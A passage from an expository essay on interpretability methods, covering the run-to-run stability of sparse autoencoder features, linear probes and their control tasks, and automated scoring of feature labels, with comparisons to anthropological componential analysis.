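| Result | 30% | about 75% |

The one-to-one pairing matters little, because both teams tried the alternative and got almost the same matches. The sizes of the dictionary and the model probably matter more. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as the dictionary grows, and that it was much lower for Llama than for the smaller models.

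Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report a third figure, 0.80 for TopK SAEs, in reply to the pessimists. This is the average cosine over all pairs, not the share of features that match. If every pair had a cosine of 0.69, the average would be 0.69, but no features would count as matched.

The unstable features in GPT-2 respond to different things than the stable ones do. The labels of unstable features often mention spelling, as in "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words". The word "substring" occurs in 39% of the labels of unstable features and 11% of the labels of stable ones, while "phrase" occurs in 4% and 32% respectively. A language model that saw only the labels could tell the two groups apart 88% of the time.

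Unstable features also seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off randomly chosen features of each kind and measured how much this worsened the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions from it. Unstable features are active less than half as often as stable ones, so the team switched off four times as many. Even so, removing the unstable features did little damage, much less than removing the stable ones.

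That does not hold for every unstable feature. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked features by importance, measured by how much worse the model's predictions become when a feature is set to zero. In five models, including GPT-2, only 5–11% of the top 50 features recurred in another run, compared with 47–63% of the whole dictionary.

The cause is that a few numbers in these networks' activations become enormous at some tokens, so a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variance. An SAE may rebuild this direction from one feature that points along it, or from several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel. Each run tends to use several features, and the set differs between runs. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of top-50 features that recurred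 rose to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models.

The two findings are compatible. Unstable features with large effects make up only about 1% of a dictionary, and Delisle and Tan also found that important features recur slightly more often across the whole dictionary. So a typical unstable feature has little effect on the output, but researchers who choose features to study by their effect may well choose the exceptions.

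### Why more than one dictionary fits

A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more directions than the activation has numbers. The directions then can't all be independent, so some weighted sum of them, with weights that aren't all zero, comes to zero. Adding that sum to any description of an activation gives a different description of the same activation. For example, the three directions 120 degrees apart cancel when added in equal amounts, so we can write (1, 0) as the first direction alone, or as twice the first plus one each of the other two.

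The sparsity requirement is supposed to rule out the longer description. Whether it always leaves just one depends on the spark of the dictionary, which is the size of the smallest set of directions that are not independent. If *D* is the dictionary and *z* is a list of feature activities,

$$\mathrm{spark}(D) = \min\{\lVert z \rVert_0 : Dz = 0,\ z \neq 0\}$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of entries in *z* that are not zero. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, give the standard condition: if spark(*D*) > 2*m*, no activation has two different descriptions with at most *m* active features each. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose *y* and *y′* are two such descriptions of one activation. Then *D*(*y* − *y′*) = 0, and *y* − *y′* has at most 2*m* nonzero entries. But by the condition, a list that isn't all zeros and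 that *D* turns into zero has more than 2*m*. So *y* and *y′* are the same. Our three directions have a spark of 3, which guarantees a unique description with one active feature but not with two.

All this assumes that we already have the dictionary. Song and colleagues rely on a stronger theorem. If two dictionaries meet the spark condition and both reconstruct the same sufficiently varied data exactly, with *k* active features per example, then they are identical except for the order and scale of their features. They argue that TopK training pushes an SAE towards these conditions. In their test on artificial data with 16 known features, three of them active at a time, the TopK features matched the true ones with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, against 0.63 for the ReLU version.

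To ensure that the data are varied enough, the theorem uses *k* times the square of the number of ways to choose *k* features from the dictionary, where *k* is the number of features active at once. For the GPT-2 SAEs, with 64 active features out of 16,384, this is about 10³⁶³ examples. Far fewer can be enough in practice, since Song and colleagues used 50,000 artificial examples where the formula gives 940,800. The requirement of exact reconstruction is a bigger obstacle, because SAEs trained on real language models always leave some error.

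The teams disagree about which kind of SAE is more stable on real activations. Song and colleagues favour TopK, but Paulo and Belrose, and also Gerasimov and colleagues, got better agreement from ReLU with a penalty. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) say in *Ablating Archetypes* that different numbers of features that never fire may explain part of the discrepancy.

### A stable dictionary is not enough

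Even two runs with identical dictionaries can differ in which features are active. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove this in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* with a construction that can be illustrated in two dimensions. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5. The activation (3, 3) is three times the first plus three times the second. It is also √5 times the third plus √5 times the fourth. Each description is exact and uses two features. When a dictionary allows two equally sparse descriptions of the same activation, then for any encoder there is another that reconstructs every activation equally well but activates different features on some of them.

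The explainer writes a feature's label from the passages on which the feature is active. For ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, Nelson and colleagues found that matched directions from two runs had an average cosine of 0.81, in line with Song's figure. But only about 40% of the features active on a token in either run were active on it in both.

The two descriptions of (3, 3) do differ in total activity, which is 6 in the first and about 4.5 in the second. A penalty on total activity would therefore favour the second. TopK has no such penalty, but the ReLU version does, which probably helps explain why its results are so repeatable. Delisle and Tan got a similar effect by adding the penalty to TopK on GPT-2. The share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active features and the reconstruction quality hardly changed.

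Nelson and colleagues looked for a condition that would exclude the flaw. The classical one is the restricted isometry property, which requires that an activation be about as long as the list of activities that produces it:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

for some small δ. Subtracting one description of (3, 3) from the other gives the list (3, 3, −√5, −√5), whose squared length is 28, while the activation it produces is zero. No δ below 1 allows that. In effect, features that occur together have to be nearly at right angles to one another.

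Checking this for every possible combination of features is infeasible. Nelson and colleagues propose an approximate version that covers only combinations drawn from the data, each consisting of the features active on one example together with those active on another. They prove that if two SAEs satisfy this version, with small reconstruction errors and sufficiently varied data, their dictionaries and activities nearly agree, apart from order and sign. The remaining difference shrinks to zero along with the error. When they later checked the proof in the proof language Lean, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, they found that one assumption about the variety of the data was too weak and replaced it.

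### Attempts to make the runs agree

Nelson and colleagues then modified the TopK SAE in three steps. They let features have negative activity, added a penalty for violating the approximate condition, and replaced the simple encoder with one that works in several passes. In the table, "direction" is the average cosine between matched directions, and "active set" is the share of features active in either run that are active in both.

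| | Artificial data: direction | Artificial data: active set | Pythia-160M: direction | Pythia-160M: active set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| with negative activity | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| and the penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| and the new encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On artificial data, the full version learns almost exactly the same features each time it is trained. On a real language model, it is slightly less consistent between runs than the TopK SAE it was meant to improve, although its reconstruction is the best of the four. The simplest change improves consistency most on the real model. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training runs get stuck in different local optima, which a better encoder doesn't prevent.

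Wang and colleagues tried to give the features a fixed order. They trained the SAE so that the first feature has to reconstruct the input as well as it can alone, then the first two together, and so on. On artificial data with 100 known features, the average cosine similarity with the true features rose from 0.479 to 0.814. On Gemma-2-2B, the early features were more stable than those of a rival method that orders features in groups, but the average stability of all 4,096 features was lower.

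A simpler remedy is to train several SAEs and keep the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from a number of runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often. After a little further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, with far fewer unstable features. During that training, however, some features drifted towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that these directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

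In the GPT-2 experiments, longer training reduced the share of unstable features at first, but the share then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

### Burling's problem again

Some of the disagreement may come from the network rather than the training. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, show that Llama 3.1 8B represents many concepts along curves or curved surfaces. The days of the week, for example, lie on a loop, and moving an activation along it from Wednesday towards Thursday smoothly shifts the model's output from one day to the other.

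An SAE has to describe such a loop with straight directions. If the loop lies in a plane, two axes are enough, and any rotated pair would work equally well. The SAE can also use many features that each cover a short stretch of the loop, and the boundaries between stretches could fall anywhere. Bhalla and colleagues therefore expect different runs to give different but equally valid dictionaries.

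The GPT-2 experiments fit this account. The directions of the unstable features occupy fewer dimensions than those of the stable ones, and the subspace they span in one run also accounts for most of the unstable features in another. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial case with 80 independent features and 20 more that lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared almost every time and the 20 about a quarter of the time. They add that this doesn't prove every unstable feature in a real model arises the same way.

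A subspace with several possible sets of axes is very close to what Burling described in 1964, though the connection does not appear in either literature. The words *man*, *woman*, *boy* and *girl* can be split evenly in three ways, and a word's place in any two of the splits determines its place in the third. The three possible pairs of features therefore carry the same information. They differ only in which two distinctions the analyst treats as basic, just as the same plane can be described with different pairs of axes.

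Hymes's reply to Burling depended on how likely an analyst was to arrive at each solution, which nobody could measure. For an SAE, we can measure this by running the procedure again. In the GPT-2 experiments, about half the features come up practically every time, so Hymes was right about them. About a tenth almost never come back. Burling's objection still applies to those features individually, but much less to the subspace they share.

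Extra runs aren't always needed to tell which features will recur. Lim and colleagues predicted this from six measurements on a single SAE. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their method ranks the stable one higher 87% of the time. The best single predictor was having many close neighbours in the dictionary, which surprised them because they had expected every run to find the isolated directions.

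Chomsky's weaker demand, for a procedure that can compare two analyses, is also easier to meet here, since the loss scores every dictionary on new text. But Ghosh and colleagues found that dictionaries with nearly the same reconstruction quality can have mostly different features. The score rules out bad dictionaries but leaves many good ones, much as simplicity did for the four words.

### When agreement is evidence

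Features that recur in every run of an SAE are not necessarily features the network uses, because researchers can produce agreement by design, just as numbering the four words alphabetically gives the same result every time. Archetypal SAEs, a variant that builds each direction as a blend of typical activations, had a reputation for being very stable. Brzozowski and Chung noticed that in the published experiments every run began with the same dictionary, so the runs agreed before training started. When they gave the variant random starting points, its runs moved closer together, but only about half as fast as those of an ordinary TopK SAE. They reserve the word "stabilization" for runs that begin apart and converge, and only that kind of agreement is evidence about the data.

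Real convergence doesn't show that the features are objective either. All the runs share a loss, a network and a body of text, and a bias in any of these will turn up in every run. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) makes the same distinction in general terms, between representations that are consistent and those that are consistently correct. Nelson and colleagues claim only consistency for their SAEs. They call it a bare minimum, because if two runs suggest different mechanisms, at least one must be wrong.

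Bhalla and colleagues would say that two incompatible dictionaries can both be correct. The disagreement is about what a dictionary is supposed to describe. If it is meant to list the particular directions the network computes with, at least one of the two is wrong. If its directions are only meant to cover, together, a region that the network uses, both may be correct, but it would be a mistake to label each direction as though it stood for something by itself. The first reading is at least possible for the stable features, while the second seems more likely for the unstable ones.

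There is some evidence that recurring features reflect the network and not just the method. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the features still received plausible labels, but the share that was stable collapsed.

To establish validity in the full sense, researchers have to intervene by changing a feature and watching the output. The masking experiments are a first step, and no anthropologist could do anything similar with a kinship term. But a successful intervention doesn't show that the feature is unique. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a direction that researchers can change to make a model more or less likely to refuse requests. Other structures in the model may also represent refusal, and the experiment would not reveal them.

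An effect on the output can even come from the SAE itself. Delisle and Tan split the contribution of each top-50 feature into the part along the dominant direction and the rest. Removing only the rest caused 88–100% of the damage to predictions in the four models they tested. We should expect this if the SAE's features had been cancelling one another's unwanted components, so that removing one left some of those components uncancelled.

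## Do probes avoid the problem by choosing the features in advance?

In probing, the researcher names a concept first and then looks for a direction that matches it. Unlike an SAE feature, the direction doesn't need a label afterwards.

### Training a probe

Take again the probe for whether a sentence is about the past or the future. The researcher marks each example with *y* = 1 for the past or *y* = 0 for the future, and records the activation *x* at one layer, often at the last token. The usual way to find the weights *w* and the offset *b* is logistic regression, which turns the score *w · x + b* into a probability:

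$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

With *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = 0, the activation (1, 1) has a score of 1, so the probe gives the sentence a 73% chance of being about the past. For (0, 2) the score is −2 and the chance is 12%. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make the following small, averaged over the examples:

$$-y \ln p - (1-y)\ln(1-p) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first two terms grow when the probe gives the right answer a low probability, and the last keeps the weights small. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences. Besides accuracy, researchers often report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random example of the concept scores higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

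### Whose categories?

Anthropologists used the terms *etic* and *emic* for the distinction behind the worry about choosing features in advance. The linguist Kenneth Pike coined them in the 1950s from *phonetic* and *phonemic*. An etic category is one that the analyst brings, and an emic category is one that the people being studied use themselves. For example, the *p* in *pin* comes with a puff of air and the *p* in *spin* doesn't. A phonetician can record this difference in any language, but Hindi speakers use it to tell words apart and English speakers don't.

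In kinship studies, the notation for relatives (MoBr and so on) was etic, and the features were supposed to be emic. When Goodenough warned about English translations, he was warning against confusing the two. The English category "fish" is etic when applied to Truk, where the word *iik* also covers whales.

A probe's concept is etic because someone chose it before looking at the network. If a network grouped whales with fish, a probe for "fish" could still be very accurate, because the activations for whales and fish could be alike in one respect and differ in another. We couldn't tell from the probe's accuracy that the network's own category was wider.

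Probes also learn from mistakes in their labels. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found this problem in a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, and where it disagreed with the labels, the feature often looked right. Three language models then voted on 1,000 of the sentences and contradicted about a quarter of the labels. On those disputed sentences, the feature agreed with the vote considerably more often than an ordinary probe.

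### Is the structure in the activations or in the probe?

A flexible enough classifier can learn almost any set of labels, so high accuracy may reflect the probe's own capacity to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, using 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred. *Ran* might always count as a conjunction, for example. A probe can get such tags right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

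| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate, but the second could have learned nearly any assignment of tags to words, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although the linear probe also memorised a great deal.

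Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise.

The control task assumes that the activations contain nothing that helps with random tags, but they contain the word's identity, which alone determines the tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption for a similar reason. Its own method reached 74.5% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective probe, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

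Researchers still use control tasks, but adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with early states, so a probe could predict well from position alone. To rule this out, the paper shuffles the real labels among states at the same position and retrains the probes. All 50 of its main probes outperform the versions trained on shuffled labels.

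### Predicting human-made features

Some studies use componential features as the probe's targets. In 2016 the neurologist Jeffrey Binder and colleagues published what they called a "componential semantic representation", which describes 535 English words using 65 attributes. They chose attributes, such as taste, brightness and emotional qualities, that they could link to known brain systems. Volunteers rated how strongly each word went with each attribute.

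In *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models*, Utsumi (2018) trained a mapping from word vectors (lists of numbers, learned from text, that represent words) to these attributes and tested it on words left out of training. *Deriving Contextualised Semantic Features from BERT (and Other Transformer Model) Embeddings* (2020) proposed extending this to words in context, using BERT, a language model from Google. A successful mapping may seem to show that the vectors contain the attributes.

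Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) tested that conclusion on BERT's input layer in *Prediction is not Explanation*. They kept 62 of Binder's attributes and measured how well the predicted ranking of attributes matched the real one. The correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.01 for a baseline of random numbers. They then replaced every rating with the difference in length between the word and the attribute's name, which is 3 for *sun* and *bright*. The correlation for these meaningless ratings was still above 0.7.

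They suspect that the many tied ranks are the cause. Another likely reason is that words of similar length get nearly the same ranking, so a mapping could do well without using the word's identity.

They also tried the McRae norms, in which people listed properties of 541 nouns in their own words. These features are closer to emic, but two-thirds of them belong to only one noun, so a mapping can't learn them from the other nouns. On a scale from 0 to 1, BERT's vectors scored 0.25 at predicting the features. Using the features to predict themselves scored only 0.27. When the team gave every noun random categories, so that a raven might be a fruit or a building, the score fell only to 0.23.

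A different measure did distinguish Binder's ratings from the nonsense attributes. For each word, the team compared the ten nearest neighbours based on the predicted attributes with the ten based on the real ones. With Binder's ratings, 56% matched, compared with 30% for the word lengths and 19% for random numbers. The vectors evidently reflect which words are alike, but that doesn't identify the features that make them alike, because different features can produce the same similarities. Romney and D'Andrade had much the same difficulty when they used similarity judgements to choose between analyses of kinship. BERT may still represent Binder's attributes, but the 0.74 is poor evidence that it does.

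### Concepts that come with company

A control task with random labels also can't show whether a probe relies on the concept or on something that usually accompanies it. So *Understanding AI from the Inside* goes too far when it takes high selectivity to mean that the activations genuinely encode the target property.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) compares two imaginary probes for whether a restaurant review praises the service. Let *T* be 1 if a review praises the service and 0 if not, and let *N* be the same for the food. The first probe computes *T* and the second computes *T* + ½*N*. The second gives every review that praises the service a score of at least 1 and every other review at most ½. Both probes therefore rank all the reviews that praise the service above all those that don't, but the second also responds to the food.

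Real probes also respond to features other than the one they were trained to detect. Klein trained probes for service on reviews in which the verdicts on food and service agreed 90% of the time, then changed only what a review said about the food. Among probes on the model Qwen2.5-7B that were statistically as good as the best, this change moved the service score by 54–83% of the gap between good and bad service. For probes that distinguished surgeons from nurses in short biographies, changing only the person's gender moved the score by 9–42% of the gap between surgeons and nurses, although 65 of these probes were equally accurate.

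Probes respond to irrelevant words mostly because of their training examples. Words like *I* and *my* are about as common in positive product reviews as in negative ones. When Klein chose training reviews so that these words went with negative opinions, the probes began to respond to them. With balanced examples, the systematic effect mostly disappeared.

Klein could reduce the effect even with unbalanced examples. On the biographies, removing gender differences from the activations before training, and choosing among probes by how well they did on atypical cases, cut the average shift from 22% to 3% with almost no loss of accuracy. But someone has to think of gender first, so the analyst's categories enter a second time, as a list of things the probe should ignore.

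### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A probe reads activations without affecting them, so even a perfectly accurate one might detect information the model never uses. One way to test this is to delete the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the model performs worse.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that deleting the direction a probe reads doesn't delete the information. Suppose an activation holds the same fact twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first number. Deleting that direction leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can read the fact from the second number. The model's performance collapses if it relies on the first number and doesn't change if it relies on the second, so neither result shows whether the model needs the fact.

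In small models that Jiang trained on formal tasks, new probes recovered almost all of their accuracy after such a deletion. One task was to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, and another was to track a running combination of permutations. On these two tasks, deleting one direction reduced the models' performance by at most 5%, which would suggest that the models did not use the information. Jiang then used amnesic probing, an older technique that deletes one direction after another until new probes fail or a limit is reached. In nine of ten combinations of task and model, this removed 78–98% of the above-chance accuracy, while deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 4%.

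The exception was one training run in which Jiang removed 23 directions. A new probe then did barely better than chance, but the model solved the task as well as before. A linear probe had been able to read the fact at that layer, but the model did not need it there, at least not in a form that such a probe can read.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, which they told to answer factual questions falsely. They expressed the probe's direction *w* in terms of SAE features, with *w · dᵢ* as the weight of feature *i*. They ranked the features by this weight and also by how much the model's choice between "True" and "False" depended on them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

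Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 10.5% of the answers on average. Removing the same number that only the probe ranked high changed 5.9%, and removing random ones changed 1.0%. So the probe's direction mixes components that matter a lot to the model's answers with others that matter less.

*Language Unalignability* (2026) proposes measuring the gap by subtracting the effect of an intervention from the probe's accuracy above chance, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. It predicts large gaps for concepts specific to one culture. Such gaps would quantify the anthropologists' worry, but so far the prediction is a hypothesis with one case study.

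### Known and unknown concepts

Probes on the activations usually beat SAE features at detecting a concept chosen in advance. Kantamneni and colleagues compared them on 113 yes-or-no tasks. They had expected SAE features to help when examples were few, unbalanced or mislabelled, but found no average improvement in any of these cases. One SAE feature detected mentions of living rooms almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the team translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase.

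Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and varied how strongly two of these were correlated. Probes identified the concepts better than SAEs did until the correlation reached about 0.9. Most SAE features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over about ten features. Changing the best feature for a concept often affected other concepts.

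The same pattern appears outside language. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) reports that, in a model that predicts protein structures, probes scored 0.82 at detecting strands, a common structure, while the best single SAE feature scored 0.51. A probe that used all the SAE features did about 97% as well as one on the raw activations, so the information was still in the features but spread across them.

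Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept results like these but argue that the experiments test the wrong thing. Detection takes a concept as its input, whereas other tasks have to produce one, as when someone asks which properties of a headline attract readers. An SAE can supply a list of candidates, and the researcher then picks those that predict the outcome. In another example, a model had just finished a line of verse ending in "grab it", and a feature for "rabbit" was already active. This suggested that the model had chosen its next rhyme before starting the next line, and interventions confirmed it. A researcher with only probes would have had to guess the word before testing for it.

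Errors also do less harm in discovery than in detection. If researchers use an SAE to form the hypothesis that surprise attracts readers, they can then label headlines for surprise themselves and test the hypothesis without the SAE. When a detector misses half the cases, no similar later step corrects for the misses.

This is a convincing defence of SAEs, though the division isn't strict. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that separated human from AI-written text by responding to punctuation, which led them to discover that the AI texts in their collection ended in full stops more often. They later reached the same conclusion by running an ordinary probe on other text and looking at where it scored highest. Peng and colleagues also concede that people need not be persuaded if they think the important problems, such as steering a model, involve known concepts.

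Componential analysts wanted to discover features, and a probe would have helped them less with this than an SAE might. A probe could have tested Goodenough's even-or-odd variable for Moala only after he had thought of it.

### A different kind of objectivity

The advantage of a logistic regression probe over an SAE is that training is guaranteed to give the same weights from any starting values, because the loss has a single minimum. This holds only if the examples, layer and penalty stay the same, and Klein's equally accurate probes differed in such choices.

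Probes give up explicitness in choosing features, the step where componential analysis most lacked it. An SAE produces its features by a fixed procedure, whereas with a probe the analyst again chooses them by judgement. Neither method shows that its features are valid without interventions. Even a successful intervention on a probe's concept would leave open whether the network uses that concept or a slightly different one that nobody has proposed. Chomsky would have called this kind of test an evaluation procedure, which he thought was as much as linguists could reasonably ask for.

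## Can the labels given to features be checked objectively?

Unlike a probe, an SAE feature is named after it has been found, so the name can be tested. If a label describes well what activates a feature, someone who has only the label should be able to predict where the feature is active in text they haven't seen. Romney and D'Andrade's triads were an earlier outside check of this kind, but they relied on students' opinions about which words were alike. For a model feature, a computer can check the predictions against the feature's actual activations.

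### From passages to a score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe an open-source procedure that many later studies use. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on ten million tokens of text and record where each feature is active.
2. Show the explainer 40 short passages on which the feature is active, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. The explainer writes a label.
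3. Give the scorer the label and another set of passages, and compare its predictions with the recorded activity.

The third step has several versions. In simulation, which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2023 for single neurons, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature is active on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. In detection, the scorer only decides whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature. Detection and fuzzing can be scored by the share of correct answers, so guessing gets about 0.5 when half the passages are correct examples.

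The instructions to the scorer include a small example of detection. The label is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", and there are five texts. Suppose one scorer takes the label narrowly, as covering only tight ends, and another takes it broadly, as covering all positions:

| Text is about | Feature active? | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
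| a tight end | yes | yes | yes |
| months in *The Lord of the Rings* | no | no | no |
| a defensive end | no | no | yes |
| videos that can't carry ads | no | no | no |
| two tackles and a guard | yes | no | yes |

Each scorer gets four out of five right, or 0.8, but the narrow reading misses one of the two active texts, while the broad one wrongly marks an inactive text as active. The label "offensive positions in American football" would have scored 1. So the score shows that the label is flawed, but not whether to widen or narrow it.

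In their main tests, Paulo and colleagues used 100 active and 100 inactive passages per feature. The median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, compared with 0.51 for labels assigned at random. They also had people rate how well 81 labels described particular passages. The rank correlation between these ratings and the scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Simulation costs $3,600 or more per 100,000 features when Llama is the scorer, compared with about $600 to $700 for the other two.

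The procedure is explicit because it runs without human judgement once someone has written the instructions and chosen the text. It measures something close to what Burling wanted componential analysts to settle for, a rule that correctly predicts use.

### Too broad and too narrow

A label can get a nearly perfect detection score and still be much too broad. Suppose a feature is active in one passage out of every 1,000, and its label fits that passage and two others. A scorer applies the label correctly to 100 active passages and 100 randomly chosen inactive ones. The scorer recognises every active passage and makes an average of 0.2 mistakes on the inactive ones, because the label fits only 2 in 999 of them. The expected score is therefore 99.9%. But in ordinary text, the feature is inactive in two thirds of the passages that fit the label.

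This isn't unusual. Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active in less than 0.1% of the text, so random inactive passages rarely resemble the active ones. The test can't distinguish a feature that is active on a word only in certain contexts from one that is always active on that word, because the word rarely appears in the inactive sample.

When a label is too narrow, the usual cause is the choice of passages given to the explainer. Often these are only the passages on which the feature is most active. For one feature, such passages produced a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. When the explainer was given passages from the whole range of activity, its label also covered colloquial uses such as "buff" and the name "Buffy". The wider label scored 0.93 on detection and the narrower one 0.74. The narrow label would probably have looked fine if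 the scorer had also been given only the passages with the highest activity.

A wider sample doesn't always help. For another feature, the passages that activated it most strongly led to a clear label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89. Passages from the whole range of activation led to a vague label about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.54. Someone has to choose between the two ways of sampling, or try both and keep the higher-scoring label.

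A single label can also score well on one measure and badly on another. The label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. It was specific enough to identify the right words once they were marked, but almost any English sentence contains such a verb, so it did not help to pick out passages. Across 800 labels, simulation and detection scores had a rank correlation of only 0.44. Paulo and colleagues sensibly recommend using more than one score, but the scores then need weights, and there is no obvious way to set them.

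### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

We can also test the scores by applying them where there should be little to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They then labelled and scored 100 features from each SAE.

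In many settings, the features of the random networks scored about as well as those of the trained ones. The gap was wider for the smallest models than for the larger ones. Scores dropped to around chance only when the team replaced the input with fresh noise at every token, so that a word no longer had the same representation each time it occurred.

This explains most of the result. A random network still turns each word into a consistent pattern of numbers, and an SAE can learn to detect the pattern for a single word. One feature in a random network was most active on the word "small", and its label referred to adjectives describing size. Another was active on "Stark", as in Starkville and Tony Stark. The explainer described it as nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something, which sounds sophisticated but has little to do with the feature.

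Heap and colleagues distinguished the networks with a different measure, the entropy of a feature's activity over tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token *t*. A feature active only on "small" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight different words has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained networks but tended to stay lower in the random ones. Only the trained networks had features that were active on many different words and still fitted their labels well.

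So the label scores were not exactly wrong, since a feature that is active on "small" has an easily described pattern of activity in any network. But a high average score is not evidence that the SAE has found something the network learned. Heap and colleagues claim no more than this, and say that SAEs may well capture more from trained networks than from random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. The features from their untrained copy of GPT-2 also received plausible labels but rarely recurred between runs.

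Randomising the SAE instead of the network gives mixed results. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, features from an untrained SAE scored 0.55 on fuzzing, barely above chance. But Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while keeping some parts, such as the feature directions, at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. Evidently an SAE needs some training before its features are easy to label, but it doesn't need to learn the directions freely.

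It is also doubtful that a difference of 0.03 means much, since each of these scores came from a single run. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited a standard set of SAE tests and found that results for the same SAE vary more between repeated runs than researchers had assumed.

### Testing labels on harder text

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, observe that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to ignore features with several meanings. To address the broad labels, they look for sentences that don't activate the feature but closely resemble ones that do, because these are more likely to show that a label is false. Goodenough similarly changed one condition in the definition of *uncle* to see whether a different word applied, though the parallel is not mentioned in either literature.

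Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, suspect that some features that seem to detect reasoning actually detect only words that usually accompany it. They test this by inserting those words into other text and by having a language model look for counterexamples.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that writes its own sentences to test hypotheses about a feature. It starts with four hypotheses, based on the ten passages that activate the feature most. For each hypothesis, it writes a sentence that should activate the feature if the hypothesis is correct, runs the sentence through the model and checks the result. It then accepts, rejects or revises the hypothesis, or tries another sentence. It continues until it has settled every hypothesis or reached a limit on the number of rounds.

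One feature of the model Qwen3-4B had the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'" on Neuronpedia, a public website that collects features and their labels. SAGE tested the feature on sentences with "won't" and "don't", and it stayed inactive. The revised label specifies the contraction in "can't". A feature of Gemma-2-2B for locks in multithreaded code likewise did not respond to text about someone turning the lock on a door.

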